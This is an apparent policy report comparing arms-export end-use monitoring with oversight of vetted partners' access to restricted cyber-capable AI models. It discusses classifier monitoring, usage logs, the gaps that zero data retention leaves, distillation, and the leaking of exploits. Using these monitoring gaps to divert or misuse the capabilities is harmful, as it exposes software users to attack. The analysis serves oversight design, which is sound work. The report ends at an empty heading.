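# Verifying end use of restricted AI capabilities granted to vetted partners

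## What is end-use verification, and why does it now matter for AI?

End-use verification means checking that the recipient of something dangerous uses it as agreed. The practice comes from the arms trade. A government that sells missiles wants to know that the buyer still has them, stores them properly and fires them only for the reasons in the contract. AI companies now face a similar problem because they give some models only to organisations they have approved.

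In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write the code to exploit them, without human help. Largely for that reason, the company decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to some organisations that maintain important software and limited them to defensive security work. Under the current terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved company may by default do security work only on its own code, products and infrastructure.

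Suppose a maker of hospital software joins and promises to run the model on its own code and fix any flaws it finds. To check that the company keeps this promise, Anthropic's staff can read its requests, if they are recorded, but can't easily tell whose code is in them. Hospital software, like most software, contains many open-source parts that other firms also use, so a flaw in one of those parts is a flaw in all their products. The wording of a request may be exactly the same whether it leads to a repair or a break-in.

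### The vocabulary

Arms exporters already have terms for these things. *Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020), a paper for the peace research institute SIPRI, defines the end user as whoever may use an item and the end use as how they may use it. Diversion occurs when the item passes to someone the exporter never approved, or when the approved holder puts it to a use the exporter never approved. Exporters usually get a written promise, called an end-user certificate, that states who will use the item, for what, and under what limits on passing it on.

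In the hospital case, the software company is the end user, repairing its own code is the end use, and the program terms take the place of the certificate. Anthropic has also adopted the arms exporters' term, listing the risk that advanced capabilities "could be diverted" among the factors it weighs when considering an applicant.

The risk continues after the buyer takes delivery. Sweden supplied AT-4 portable rocket launchers to Venezuela in the 1980s, and in 2008 some of them turned up with the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army. Varisco and colleagues argue that the risk lasts until somebody destroys the weapon or uses it up.

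### Three ways to break the promise

US arms law is more specific than the word "diversion" suggests. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes between purpose, transfer and security violations.

A purpose violation is use for something the agreement does not allow. Between 2013 and 2018, the US government gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces that fight smuggling along the border. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that on 31 August 2018 the Guatemalan government allegedly used seven of them to intimidate US and international organisations, and that the Defense Department concluded US embassy officials were a target. The US provided the Jeeps under a counter-narcotics law that sat outside the regular monitoring program, so routine checks would not have covered this misuse. An AI partner would commit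 a similar violation by using the model to attack a competitor's servers, or by using it for extortion, which Anthropic forbids at every level of access.

A transfer violation occurs when an item reaches someone the supplier never approved. The State Department confirmed two cases, both in the same country, of a hostile non-state group operating vehicles the United States had supplied. With AI, a partner might let another firm use its account or sell a product built on the model. Anthropic requires partners to get separate approval before serving customers with the model, and can remove a partner that does so without it.

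A security violation is a failure to keep the item safe, even if nobody exploits the failure. One US partner, for example, moved its US-supplied fighter jets to bases that Washington had not approved and flew them from there. With AI, a partner can commit a security violation by mishandling an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it belongs to an approved account. Anyone who copies the key can pose as that account. Anthropic therefore requires partners to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting such keys even at the lowest level of access. A partner that left an old key active for months would be in breach even if no outsider ever found it.

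Purpose is the hardest of these to establish, partly because it must first be defined in writing. Recipients may use US arms for "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", but as of 2012 the law defined neither phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. GAO describes a case in which a foreign partner may have used an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State Department officials decided that no violation had occurred because the sales agreement had never clearly set out the limits on use. "Security work on your own code" is more specific, but still ambiguous, because much of anyone's code comes from elsewhere.

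Arms inspectors are also least able to determine purpose. They compare serial numbers with a list and check missile containers for broken seals, which tells them about custody and storage. Defense Department officials told GAO that their monitoring program checks those things but does not verify how recipients use the equipment. In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2022), the department conceded that its visitors "are unlikely to observe any misuse". An AI company's position is different because of how its partners access the model.

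### What the partner actually gets

A trained model consists of model weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the supplier's help or knowledge. Under hosted access, the partner never receives the weights. It sends requests over a network to machines run by the supplier or a cloud company, and gets back only the answers. The first group of Mythos partners got this kind of access. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's public page for the program, lists access through Anthropic's own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

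A supplier that hosts its model can screen requests with safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse". In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers catch requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement in its November release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

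So the vetted partner holds a permission, in effect a setting on its account. The provider can lift the block and still monitor requests, because a classifier can flag a request without stopping it. Anthropic requires human review of automatic flags in its cyber program by default.

Hosting also lets the supplier keep a usage log, a record of who sent what to the model, when, and what it returned or did. In June Anthropic said it would keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, use it only for safety, and then delete it in almost all cases. But some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the supplier stores neither their prompts nor the model's outputs. Customers with this exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work in the cyber program. If one of them comes under suspicion a week later, Anthropic has no log of that work to check.

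### Missiles, machine tools and models

How much of arms exporters' experience applies to AI depends on what kind of thing the supplier provides. A machine tool, such as a computer-controlled cutter that can shape parts for cars or weapons, is a relevant comparison because its owner wants it for what it makes.

| | Can someone copy it? | Can the supplier see it used? | Can the supplier switch it off? | Does its product outlast the access? |
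| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile | Only with reverse engineering and a factory | No; inspectors see it in storage | No | It makes nothing, and firing uses it up |
| Exported machine tool | Only with reverse engineering and a factory | Barely; a visit shows the machine, not everything it has cut | No, unless the maker built in a lock | Yes: the parts |
| Hosted model | In part, by training another model on its answers | Yes, request by request | Yes, at once | Yes: lists of flaws, exploits, tools |
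| Copy of model weights | Yes, exactly and very cheaply | No | No | Yes, and the access never ends |

Arms exporters mostly cannot see an item in use or switch it off, and the case of the Guatemalan Jeeps shows the consequences. Officials said the Defense Department had no authority to take the vehicles back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Guatemala used Defense Department-provided jeeps to intimidate US Embassy, GAO finds*. The department could still withhold further deliveries, and The Washington Times reported that it halted the transfer of 38 more Jeeps, worth nearly $3 million. By contrast, an AI company that hosts its model can cut off access that a partner already has.

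Someone can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The people who do this have no obligation to add safeguards. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill its models.

The bigger weakness is probably the output. Closing a partner's account doesn't delete the list of flaws the partner has already saved, and that list stays dangerous until everyone with the affected software has installed a fix. Partners may also be allowed to share output. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its rules in May 2026 so that partners could share findings, tools and code with outsiders at their own discretion. There is a good reason for this, since others can't fix a flaw that partners aren't allowed to mention. But it also means that an outsider's possession of a tool from the program is not, by itself, evidence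 of a violation.

One remedy is to give customers less access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan to give more customers only the model's results, such as a patch or a security alert, with no way to prompt it for an exploit. The company argues that the riskiest behaviour comes with direct access, which seems right. But a careful reader can still work out from a patch where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Someone with similar tools could write such an exploit and use it against anyone who is slow to install updates.

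The closest physical analogy to hosted access may be a machine tool that customers can use only in its maker's workshop. The maker can watch every cut and lock the door, but the customer still takes the parts home. Handing over a copy of the weights has no good analogy in the arms trade. The supplier then has nothing to inspect or turn off, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on having picked the right recipient.

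### Why the question is pressing now

End-use verification now matters for AI mostly because many more organisations are getting access to restricted models. About 50 organisations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early June, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need tools of this strength. A supplier can get to know 50 partners, but it has to rely on checks when there are hundreds of thousands. Axios reported that OpenAI also limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted researchers, governments and companies.

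The effort could be obsolete before it works. In the same June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, in which case policing one company's partners would protect only a short-lived advantage. I think this objection is fair for any single model. It is weaker against the practice as a whole, because each stronger model gives the supplier a new advantage to protect. The program is also meant to give defenders a head start, and a partner that leaked the capability in month two would give that head start to attackers.

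### What "credible" means

Nobody can verify end use completely, and US law does not require it. Since 1996 Congress has required a monitoring program that provides "reasonable assurance" of compliance, to the extent practicable. A similar standard would be fair for trusted access. A program is credible if someone is likely to notice violations, detected violations have consequences, and outsiders can confirm both.

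A verification regime can detect some violations and still fail to impose consequences. GAO found that by February 2025 the Defense Department had recorded 158 possible violations of US arms agreements, 53 of which were still open. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress. GAO selected 12 incidents for closer review and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were under way. For 10 of the 12, the State Department could produce no record of findings or actions. Some of the 158 were surely innocent, and approving a sale during an investigation does not prove that anyone ignored the result. Still, a government that saw this record would have little reason to expect serious consequences if it were caught.

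The public knows these figures because Congress can send auditors into the State Department. In its cyber program, Anthropic writes the terms, decides who meets them and can withdraw access in its "sole discretion". It may use those powers well, but a hospital whose software the model could break into can't tell unless someone outside the company can also examine the evidence.

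## How do arms exporters check buyers before and after delivery?

Arms exporters do most of their checking before delivery, when a government that doubts the buyer can refuse the export licence. Once the weapons have arrived, its officials need the buyer's permission to inspect them. Inspections after delivery are therefore rarer. They are also fairly new, as the United States began them in 1990. In the SIPRI paper *Post-shipment On-site Inspections*, Bromley, Héau and Maletta (2022) counted only 13 countries that had carried out such an inspection or created the legal means to do so.

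### One export from application to inspection

Suppose an American company wants to sell 200 automatic rifles to another country's interior ministry through a local dealer. The company first needs an end-user certificate. Under UN guidance, an authority in the importing country issues the certificate, which names a government agency as the final recipient. The ministry would declare that its border police will carry the rifles and promise not to transfer them without American consent. If the exporting government wants the right to inspect the rifles later, it usually includes that right in the certificate.

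This works less well when the recipient is a private company, because no government agency has promised anything. In November 2023, a case involving 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition and a private Polish company came to light. Switzerland now demands a written declaration from the recipient before it approves a re-export to a private company, according to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024). Switzerland also blacklisted the Polish firm, Swissinfo reported. The firm declined to discuss specific transactions but said all its dealings met official requirements.

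Once it has the certificate, the American company applies to the State Department for a licence. Officials compare the names of the parties to the deal, such as the ministry and the dealer, with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. A match proves little, since many firms have similar names, so officials mostly use the list to choose the few deals that deserve a closer look. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches, and the department began checks on a little over 390 licences and applications, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's annual report on these checks.

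If the dealer's name comes up, the department may order a pre-licence check. Staff at the US embassy then try to find out whether the dealer exists, whether the ministry really placed the order, and whether the dealer can store 200 rifles securely. If the answers are bad, the department can deny the licence, return the application without a decision, or remove the dealer from the deal. It can also run a check after granting the licence but before the rifles ship, for instance if it receives new information about the dealer.

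After delivery, some exporting governments ask for a delivery verification certificate, a document confirming that the goods arrived. In a post-shipment verification, someone visits the ministry's armoury in person, compares the rifles' serial numbers with the shipping list and asks about any that are missing. Officials then close the case as favourable or unfavourable. After an unfavourable result, the department can update its watch list so that officials notice the dealer's next application from the start.

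### Three American programs

The United States divides this work among three departments, depending on who is selling and what.

The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers commercial sales, in which a company sells arms abroad under a government licence. Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires end-use monitoring, and the U.S. Department of State's *End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles and Defense Services Commercial Exports FY 2017* cites it as the program's legal basis. The program is small, with a staff of 10 and an annual budget of nearly $2 million, according to Bromley and colleagues in 2022. In 2021 it made 219 post-shipment checks in more than 70 countries, many of them remotely because of the pandemic.

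When the US government supplies the arms, the Defense Department follows up through a program called Golden Sentry. Because the recipient is another government, officials don't need to confirm that it exists and concentrate on the equipment. Most items get routine checks, which US military staff stationed in the country can make during other work, such as a visit to a base. Sensitive items get enhanced checks, in which officials inspect serial numbers and seals one by one. They can count a missile without opening its container if the seal is intact. In one example of an enhanced check from GAO, staff of a Security Cooperation Organization, the US military office that handles arms transfers in a partner country, inspect night-vision devices.

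An enhanced check establishes only whether each numbered device is in the armoury, but it does so conclusively. The staff who notice a problem don't decide whether it is a violation. The State Department investigates and reports to Congress, but GAO explains that it relies mainly on the Defense Department to find incidents. An incident therefore has to pass from one department to the other before anything happens to the recipient, and GAO's audits have found that it often stalls between them.

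The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools and advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. Bromley and colleagues list its program as Sentinel. BIS also runs checks before licensing and after shipment, but the buyer is often an ordinary company and the goods may sit in a factory, where a visit reveals little about past use.

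BIS rates its checks favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check is unverified when officials could not find out enough to judge, for example because they could not locate the company. BIS publishes an Unverified List of such foreign parties, and exporters face extra requirements when they deal with them. The separate category seems sensible, because a company that has moved office without telling anyone calls for a different response from one that has sold a machine to a missile factory.

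*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, attributes slower processing of licence applications at BIS to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other factors. It also reports a renewed focus on enforcement. A shortage of staff to visit buyers would matter more for end use than slow licensing, which mostly costs the exporter money. The review does not give figures for such a shortage.

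### What the Blue Lantern figures measure

The State Department publishes Blue Lantern results every year, making the programme the best source on what such checks find. In fiscal 2025 the department began about 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases, of which 27% were unfavourable. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the unfavourable share was just under a third in 2021 (*Defense Export Checks Find More Problems*), less than a third in 2022 (*Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady*) and more than a third in fiscal 2024 (*Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*).

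Unfavourable findings do not mean that about a quarter of American arms exports go astray, as the leading causes of those findings show.

| Cause of an unfavourable finding | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information, or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its receipt | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
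| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The causes for 2025 add up to 118, while 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases must have had more than one cause. Of the 118, 84 are refusals or failures to confirm something, so officials mostly got no answer. Some of those buyers were surely hiding a diversion. Others may have had a secretive head office, or a warehouse manager who objected to an American diplomat counting the stock. Many of these cases would fit BIS's "unverified" rating better than "unfavourable".

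Many of the checks take place before shipment. If embassy staff discover that a dealer has invented an interior ministry order for rifles, the case counts as unfavourable, but the system has worked, because the rifles are still in the United States and nobody has diverted them.

The deeper problem is that officials choose to check the deals that look suspicious, which is a good use of 10 people but a bad way to estimate how often buyers cheat. Suppose a country licenses 10,000 shipments in a year, its watch list flags 500 of them, and one in four of the flagged buyers is dishonest. Inspectors check 100 of the flagged shipments, find 25 bad ones and report that 25% of their checks were unfavourable. If every buyer outside the flagged group is honest, the true diversion rate is 125 in 10,000, or 1.25%. If one in ten of them cheats, another 950 shipments are diverted and the true rate is 10.75%.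 The inspectors report 25% in both cases because they never checked the other 9,500 shipments. To estimate the rate, they would also have to check some shipments at random, and use a test that could detect diversion.

For the same reason, a change from one year to the next is hard to interpret. The fall from over a third to 27% may mean that buyers behaved better. But the department also began about a third more checks in 2025, and if the extra checks went to less suspicious deals, the rate would have fallen even if buyers behaved the same. Findings of refusal to cooperate rose from 32 to 55 over the same year, which does not suggest improvement.

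Regional figures fluctuate even more. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 16.7% to 50%, and in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. But South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or about 16, so if the department closed a similar number, the 50% represents about eight cases. Europe is a better guide because it accounted for 37% of the new checks, or roughly 145. Its unfavourable share fell from 41.4% to 22%.

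### Inspection by consent

Exporting governments outside the United States inspect far less and choose their targets more narrowly. Sweden limits its inspections to five categories of light weapons and exempts 39 partner countries. Germany, Switzerland, Spain, Czechia and South Africa also concentrate on small arms and complete weapons, and on destinations where they think diversion is more likely. Others, such as Poland and Austria, can legally inspect but have done so only a handful of times. Bromley and colleagues report that Germany and Switzerland typically make around 5 to 10 inspections a year, with one or two officials assigned to the work.

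All of these governments need the buyer's consent twice. The buyer must first accept an inspection clause, normally in the end-user certificate, and later let inspectors into the country and the places where it keeps the weapons. US government assessments record buyers that refused the clause and others that refused to admit inspectors. South Africa had a public dispute with buyers over inspection and amended its export document in 2020.

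An AI company that hosts its model doesn't need this second consent, though a zero data retention contract has much the same effect as a missing inspection clause.

European governments try to make buyers more willing to consent to inspections by presenting them as cooperation. Germany has welcomed the fact that more countries now speak of "post-delivery coordination". Spain's certificate commits the buyer to "cooperate jointly" with Spanish export officials. If a German inspection finds a problem, Germany may offer help to prevent another one, such as training in safe storage. Switzerland likewise sometimes works with a buyer to improve its storage instead of automatically refusing future licences. A government that expects punishment has less reason to open its armoury, so this approach has practical value, but it also reduces the consequences for a buyer that fails an inspection.

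The Swiss system is the best documented in Europe, and its inspections are selective. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which licenses arms exports, received 2,013 applications in 2024 and refused one. That figure understates its screening, because exporters can ask informally before they apply, and SECO turned down 6 of the 16 inquiries it received that year. Its reasons included the risk that the buyer would use the weapons against civilians or pass them to someone else. According to SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), Swiss companies exported war materiel to 60 countries that year. Inspectors visited six: Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India.

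### What Swiss inspectors found

Switzerland began inspecting buyers because others discovered Swiss hand grenades in the Syrian civil war in 2012. The original buyer, the United Arab Emirates, had given them to Jordan, and they travelled on from there, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024). Since November 2012, Switzerland has been able to make an export licence conditional on the right to check on site that the buyer is keeping its promise not to re-export.

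Switzerland's treatment of Lebanon is the clearest case of a penalty. In 2016 Switzerland exported 10 assault rifles and 30 sub-machine guns to Lebanon, but inspectors could later verify only nine of the 40. They never established whether the Lebanese side had given the other 31 away or refused to show them. The Swiss economics ministry decided that the risk was high either way and stopped licensing arms exports to Lebanon until further notice, Swissinfo reported. This is a useful precedent because Switzerland acted when the buyer couldn't account for its weapons, without waiting for proof of diversion.

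Switzerland treated India more leniently. In November 2023, a Swiss delegation inspected in person only a small proportion of the weapons it had come to check. Indian officials showed the delegation others by video call, but one call failed because the internet connection was too weak. SECO rated the result "unsatisfactory". It found no evidence that India had passed on any weapons, but wrote that the weapons it hadn't seen raised that question and that it should take the result into account in future decisions. SECO carried out another inspection in India in 2024.

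If an inspector can read a weapon's serial number over a video call, the weapon probably exists and someone in the buyer's organisation can reach it. But the buyer decides where the camera points. An inspector on site can ask to see the next rack, try the lock on the door, or notice that the guard has no list of the weapons.

The next problem arose in Jordan, which had received the grenades. Swiss inspectors went there in early February 2025 to check rifles, pistols and silencers. Jordan withheld some of the weapons, and there was "no trace" of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* reported in 2026 that the delegation verified only slightly more than a third of what Switzerland had sold. SECO's report said that the result would count when Jordan applied for more weapons, but the consequences were still unclear.

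Lebanon showed inspectors less than a quarter of its weapons and lost its supply. Jordan showed little more than a third, and Switzerland's response was uncertain. Switzerland may have had good reasons for treating them differently, including unpublished ones, but a buyer could not tell from outside how many weapons it can fail to produce before the licences stop. The public learned about the Indian and Jordanian inspections partly because SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, obtained SECO's reports under freedom-of-information rules. SECO redacted parts of the Indian report before releasing it.

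By 2026 Switzerland had made about 70 inspections in 42 countries and caught several buyers that would not or could not show what they had bought. Russian customs data compiled by a trade-data company also revealed a diversion, Swissinfo reported. In 2023 three air pistols from a Swiss manufacturer reached a hunting shop in Moscow through an Indian company, despite the embargo on Russia. The manufacturer said it had known nothing about the re-export.

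### Why most exporters still do not inspect

Bromley and colleagues asked officials in 39 countries, most of them EU members, about inspections and got replies from 21. They also ran a simulated inspection with officials from eight European governments. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from exporting countries, most of them European, but it gives a good picture of why governments are reluctant to inspect.

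Governments worry about sovereignty because an inspection implies that the buyer's signature isn't enough and may bring foreigners into military sites where domestic law restricts access. The paper recommends presenting inspection as cooperation and adapting it to the buyer. Switzerland, for example, can ask a buyer to gather weapons at a few locations, and in exceptional cases it checks only a selection. Mexico and one exporter jointly reviewed Mexico's storage procedures without an on-site inspection. UN guidance also allows an independent party to inspect if both governments agree on one.

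These arrangements probably persuade some buyers, but they also weaken the inspection. If a buyer brings its rifles to one hall for the day, the inspectors can count them but don't see where the rifles are normally stored. And a clause written in friendly terms doesn't help much if the buyer decides against the inspection when the inspectors arrive. Resistance has also come up in negotiations between governments. A draft conclusion for the 2022 conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, the main international agreement on arms exports, encouraged members to develop "common standards for post-shipment controls". The members removed the phrase after some objected that it might create obligations beyond the treaty.

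Cost is another objection. One European government gave up after a pilot project because it lacked the staff and funds. The SIPRI paper replies that a country doesn't have to copy the United States. Germany and Switzerland manage with one or two officials each, and Czechia sends staff from its embassies. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) still judged in 2018 that inspections abroad used a great deal of resources. It suggested doing fewer of them, or paying others to do them, to free staff for audits of Swiss arms manufacturers. SECO can audit those companies at any time but gave such audits low priority. Auditing a manufacturer is cheaper than sending inspectors to Dhaka and may reveal false paperwork, but it would not have revealed what the Emirates did with the grenades.

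Some governments also object that an inspection only proves where the weapons were that day, and the buyer could give them away a week later. Research institutes have proposed that inspectors also check how the buyer guards its stock, so that the visit leads to better locks and record-keeping. This would help against theft and corrupt storekeepers, but buyers might see it as meddling, and it would not stop a government that decides to give its weapons away. The better defence of inspections is that a buyer who expects another visit has to keep the weapons available to show. How much this deters cheating depends on how likely the next visit is.

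SIPRI gives its least complete answer to the objection about parts. Inspectors can find a rifle by its serial number, but a component is built into another company's product, which the buyer may then export. The European governments leave parts out and concentrate on whole weapons, which is practical but leaves a large gap. GKKE (2025), the annual arms export report of a German church organisation, describes media reports that the Emirates supplied armoured vehicles to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. An Emirati company had made the vehicles and equipped them with a French system called Galix. An inspector visiting the Emirati factory could have found the French equipment fitted to a vehicle, where the paperwork said it should be.

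GKKE thinks German arms could also reach Sudan through the Emirates. In 2024 Germany approved arms exports to the Emirates worth more than €146 million. Germany's inspectors might discover that a rifle is missing there, but whether to keep selling is a political decision.

### Switzerland loosens its rules

Exporters can also lose customers by imposing strict conditions. On 29 November 2026 Swiss voters approved a looser arms export law, with 54.3% in favour according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The government argued that the country's arms industry could not survive on the home market alone and had to remain part of its partners' supply chains. Keaten (2026) reported in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that critics feared Swiss weapons would reach extremists and lawless states more easily.

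The Swiss reform makes it easier to supply 36 partner countries, among them the United States, Japan and much of Europe. Until now, buyers have generally had to sign a declaration that they will not re-export the arms, and Swiss inspectors check that they keep to it. The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026) no longer requires this declaration by default, but the government can still demand it from a state when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. The government will normally not ask for one for parts that go into an international supply chain. These rules on declarations apply to all state buyers, not only the 36 partners.

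The right to inspect depends on that declaration, since inspectors visit to check that the buyer has kept the promise in it. If Switzerland doesn't ask for a declaration, inspectors have nothing to verify. Swissinfo reported before the vote that inspections could become less frequent for this reason.

There is a reasonable argument for trusting close partners, most of which control their own exports in a similar way, and saving scarce inspectors for riskier buyers. But the American figures suggest some caution, since more than a fifth of the Blue Lantern cases closed in Europe in 2025 were unfavourable. Those cases were suspicious deals, often involving private firms rather than governments, so they show that a friendly country can contain unreliable buyers and middlemen, not that European governments break their promises. The Swiss government will decide when the law takes effect, and the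 number of future inspections will depend largely on how often it still chooses to ask for the declaration.

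## Where have these checks failed?

American auditors have found failures at every stage of end-use checking, from choosing which shipments to check to responding after a bad result. Checks by governments that publish less may well be worse, but the evidence is mostly American because US auditors can demand an agency's records and publish what they find. GAO does this for Congress, and large departments also have an inspector general, an independent auditor inside the department.

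These auditors mainly tested whether officials had made the required checks. They seldom looked for cheating buyers themselves, so their reports describe many late or missing inspections and only a few proven diversions.

### Checks that nobody made

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers exports to China and Hong Kong. The auditors reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS, the bureau in charge of dual-use goods, approved for these destinations from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. They compared the files with BIS's own deadlines and interviewed its staff.

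Over the same five years, American exporters made 9,349,553 shipments to China and Hong Kong, so BIS approved a check on about one in 14,600. It approved 62 checks in 2022, or one for every 32,600 shipments, and 238 in 2023, or one for every 8,000.

These ratios make the coverage look worse than it probably was, because the denominator is all exports. When the same office made a similar comparison in an earlier audit, BIS fairly objected that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a check. The share of sensitive exports that BIS checks matters more, but it can't be calculated from these figures. If 1% of the exports were sensitive, 642 checks would cover about one in 146 of them. If only 0.1% were sensitive, the checks would cover about one in 15, which would be a much stronger deterrent to a buyer who meant to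 divert a machine.

The more damaging finding is that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had already decided to make on shipments were still open months or years later, and that BIS had never carried out 23 of them. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million. At BIS's request, the auditors removed the descriptions of the goods from the public version.

BIS managers learned about the 99 open cases from the auditors. BIS specialists choose which shipments to check and then tell export control officers, who visit the buyers. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open each file to see whether the visit has taken place. BIS told the auditors that it had no plans to add reminders because it intended to overhaul the whole system. The auditors recommended that supervisors in the meantime track every check from approval to closure and report the open ones to the head of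 export enforcement.

BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. It also blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted the goods. After hearing about the 23 missed checks, BIS added notes to its system so that those buyers would face extra scrutiny before receiving more American goods.

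### How specialists chose what to check

Seven weeks earlier, the same office had published the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which deals with Russia and Belarus. The United States imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to both countries in February 2022, and BIS normally refuses licences for the restricted goods. Its specialists therefore look for buyers elsewhere who might send the goods on to Russia. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks that related mainly to Russia or Belarus, with these results:

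| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS defended these checks as effective because almost 20% of them, 132 in all, had unfavourable or unverified results. But 94 of those were unverified, and BIS found signs of an actual violation in only 38 cases, or 5.6% of the checks.

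The checks might have found more if BIS had chosen the shipments better. BIS has written guidelines on which transactions count as high-risk, but according to the audit, most of the eight specialists who select checks did not know about them or did not use them. Elsewhere the auditors write, more cautiously, that most did not indicate whether they used them. One specialist was not familiar with the guidelines.

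Each specialist used a different method. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Some checked whether the companies had broken the rules before, but others did not consistently mention doing so. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. They went through millions of shipping records, largely using manual searches and spreadsheets, a job that a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack.

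Without those records, nobody can determine why BIS checked these 676 transactions and not others, or whether the 5.6% reflects honest buyers or a poor choice of transactions to check.

The inspector general had already found in 2020 that specialists used different methods to choose checks, and BIS agreed to write standard procedures. When the auditors came back, they found that the guides explained how to enter data into the computer system but gave too little help with choosing which shipments to check.

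BIS agreed in 2026 to write better guidance and train its staff, but it refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that an arbitrary target would lead staff to rush inspections, and that the number depends on changing priorities and on where its officers can go. During the audit period, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations worldwide. The worry about quotas is reasonable, but BIS could estimate how many checks the risk warrants without turning that estimate into a quota. The auditors also pointed out that BIS already sets itself annual targets.

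### Missing and mistaken records

BIS supervisors base each check's final rating on its file. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 files from the Russia and Belarus checks, and 111 of them lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. The specialists produced more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked. For seven checks they could find no documents, not even the inspector's report of the visit.

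The 157 files the auditors reviewed included every unfavourable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones. The auditors chose those 25 by their own judgement. A favourable rating ends the inquiry, so a mistaken one may never be discovered, and the audit offers little reassurance about the other 519.

In Central America, the Defense Department sometimes did not know which items it had to inspect. GAO examined its monitoring in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras in 2022. For El Salvador, the department first supplied a list of 303 sensitive items that needed enhanced checks, then a second list showing that staff had checked 35. US staff in the country had wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt.

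One spreadsheet had blank columns for the location and last check date of Honduras's 70 night-vision devices. Another recorded that staff had completed every required check between April and September 2021. Officials conceded that the second spreadsheet was probably wrong, because staff had thought these devices were exempt too. Such an error is worse than a blank column because a supervisor who read the second spreadsheet would have had no reason to ask questions.

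GAO recommended that the department decide who must verify these lists. The department disagreed, saying its guidance already made staff in each country responsible for keeping an accurate list. But GAO had found that those staff made errors in all three countries, and the errors went uncorrected for years.

Routine checks can be very light. The rules require staff to observe at least one item, or group of items, in each country every quarter. GAO found that staff once met this requirement by looking at a social media post of an American-supplied plane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another time by watching five helicopters fly over an Independence Day celebration. Even so, staff in Guatemala and Honduras each completed a check every quarter in only one of the five years GAO examined.

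### Counting weapons during a war

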